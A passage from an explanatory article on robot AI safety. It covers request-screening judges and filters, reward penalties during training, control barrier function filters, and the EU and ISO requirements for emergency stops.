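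Each policy learned to avoid only one task, in simulation, and the method works only where holding still is safe. In one of Alt's tasks, holding still would be a mistake because the robot is holding a flammable spray can over a hob it has just switched off.

Builders can also leave the policy unchanged and have another model screen each request. Chen and colleagues used a VLM to judge requests and freeze the arm if necessary. It caught an average of 77% of the dangerous cases, but missed every case of property damage, such as throwing away a wallet. It also wrongly flagged 10% of the safe cases. At these rates, if 5 out of every 1,000 requests to a household robot were dangerous, the judge would catch about 4 and block about 100 harmless ones, so people would probably switch it off.

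Screening only the words takes fewer resources but works poorly when the harm is implied. Karne and Balaji tried three text filters built for chatbots, which flagged 92% to 98% of bluntly harmful requests but at most 6% of those that only implied harm. People recognised the intent in 82% of the implied cases.

### Penalising harm during training

SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning with a penalty for harm. The policy earns a reward for finishing tasks and incurs a cost for unsafe events such as collisions. If $J_R$ is the average total reward and $J_C$ the average total cost, the aim is to

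$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $d$ is the highest average cost the builders will accept. Training turns this limit into a penalty by maximising

$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the builders don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

The limit applies only to the average, so with $d=1$, a robot that has 99 harmless runs and one disaster with a cost of 100 is within it. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this approach for making safety a soft objective, with no mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is working. But if the penalty is too strong, the robot avoids useful movements because they carry some risk.

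*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid this trade-off. A second network learns from camera images whether the robot can still stay out of danger. Training rewards progress on the task when it can, but rewards only getting back to safety when the robot is near danger. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average, and the success rate was 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, notes that physical trials make reinforcement learning expensive for robots, and that a robot exploring unsafe behaviour can do real damage, whereas a chatbot in training only produces bad text. A penalty also covers only the harms that someone has included in it, so training a policy to avoid collisions does not teach it to refuse to hand a child hot coffee.

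### Filters that keep a distance from danger

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes movements that would bring the robot too close to danger. Engineers define a function $h(x)$ of the robot's situation $x$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For example, if the gripper has to stay at least 5 cm from a bottle, $h$ could be its distance from the bottle minus 5 cm. The filter then picks the movement $u$ closest to the policy's choice that doesn't use up the margin too quickly:

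$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the filter can always satisfy this condition, $h$ is called a control barrier function.

If the gripper is 20 cm from the bottle, the margin $h$ is 15 cm. With $\gamma=0.2$, the next step can reduce it by at most a fifth, or 3 cm. If the policy outputs a 5 cm move straight towards the bottle, the filter shortens it to 3 cm. The margin is then 12 cm, so the following step can reduce it by at most 2.4 cm. The margin shrinks but never falls below zero, as long as the measurements and predictions are correct.

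Filtering each movement separately fits poorly with a VLA that plans a whole chunk of movements. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) therefore describes a filter that adjusts all the movements in a chunk together. On a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle and the robot still completed its task. Its general formula allows small violations when no movement satisfies the limit exactly, so the guarantee is weaker than $h(x)\ge0$.

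A filter can also block the task itself. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a filter that stops a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also from lifting the bag.

A distance filter can't account for the meaning of a movement. Handing over a toy and handing over a knife bring the gripper equally close to a child, and turning on a stove to hurt somebody looks the same as turning it on to cook. Engineers could stop a robot from offering a knife blade first by including the blade's position in $h$, but only if they anticipate this danger and the software recognises the knife. Some filters enforce rules about particular objects, as *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work, but something still has to determine which rule applies.

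Filters and refusals therefore deal with different dangers, and a robot needs both. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar approach, with separate layers for the meaning of an action, the physical movement and how people operate the robot.

### What the rules require of a stop

A robot also needs a stop that works even if the model is wrong. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027. It requires a control that brings a machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the controls that start it. Most machines also need an emergency stop device; the exceptions are hand-held machines and those where the device wouldn't reduce the risk.

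People must be able to see the emergency device clearly and reach it quickly. It has to work in every operating mode and stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Releasing it may allow a restart but must not cause one. Under the regulation, the device is a backup, so a manufacturer can't use it in place of other safeguards.

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it but leaves the power on. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, requires both an emergency stop and a protective stop, which safety sensors can trigger.

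The hold that Liu and colleagues trained keeps the motors powered, so it most resembles a category 2 stop and couldn't serve as an emergency stop, however reliable it became. *VITA-E*'s spoken "halt" also depends on the model understanding the command. Cutting the power can also be dangerous if it makes the gripper open, so the kitchen robot would need a gripper that keeps hold of the knife when the power goes off.
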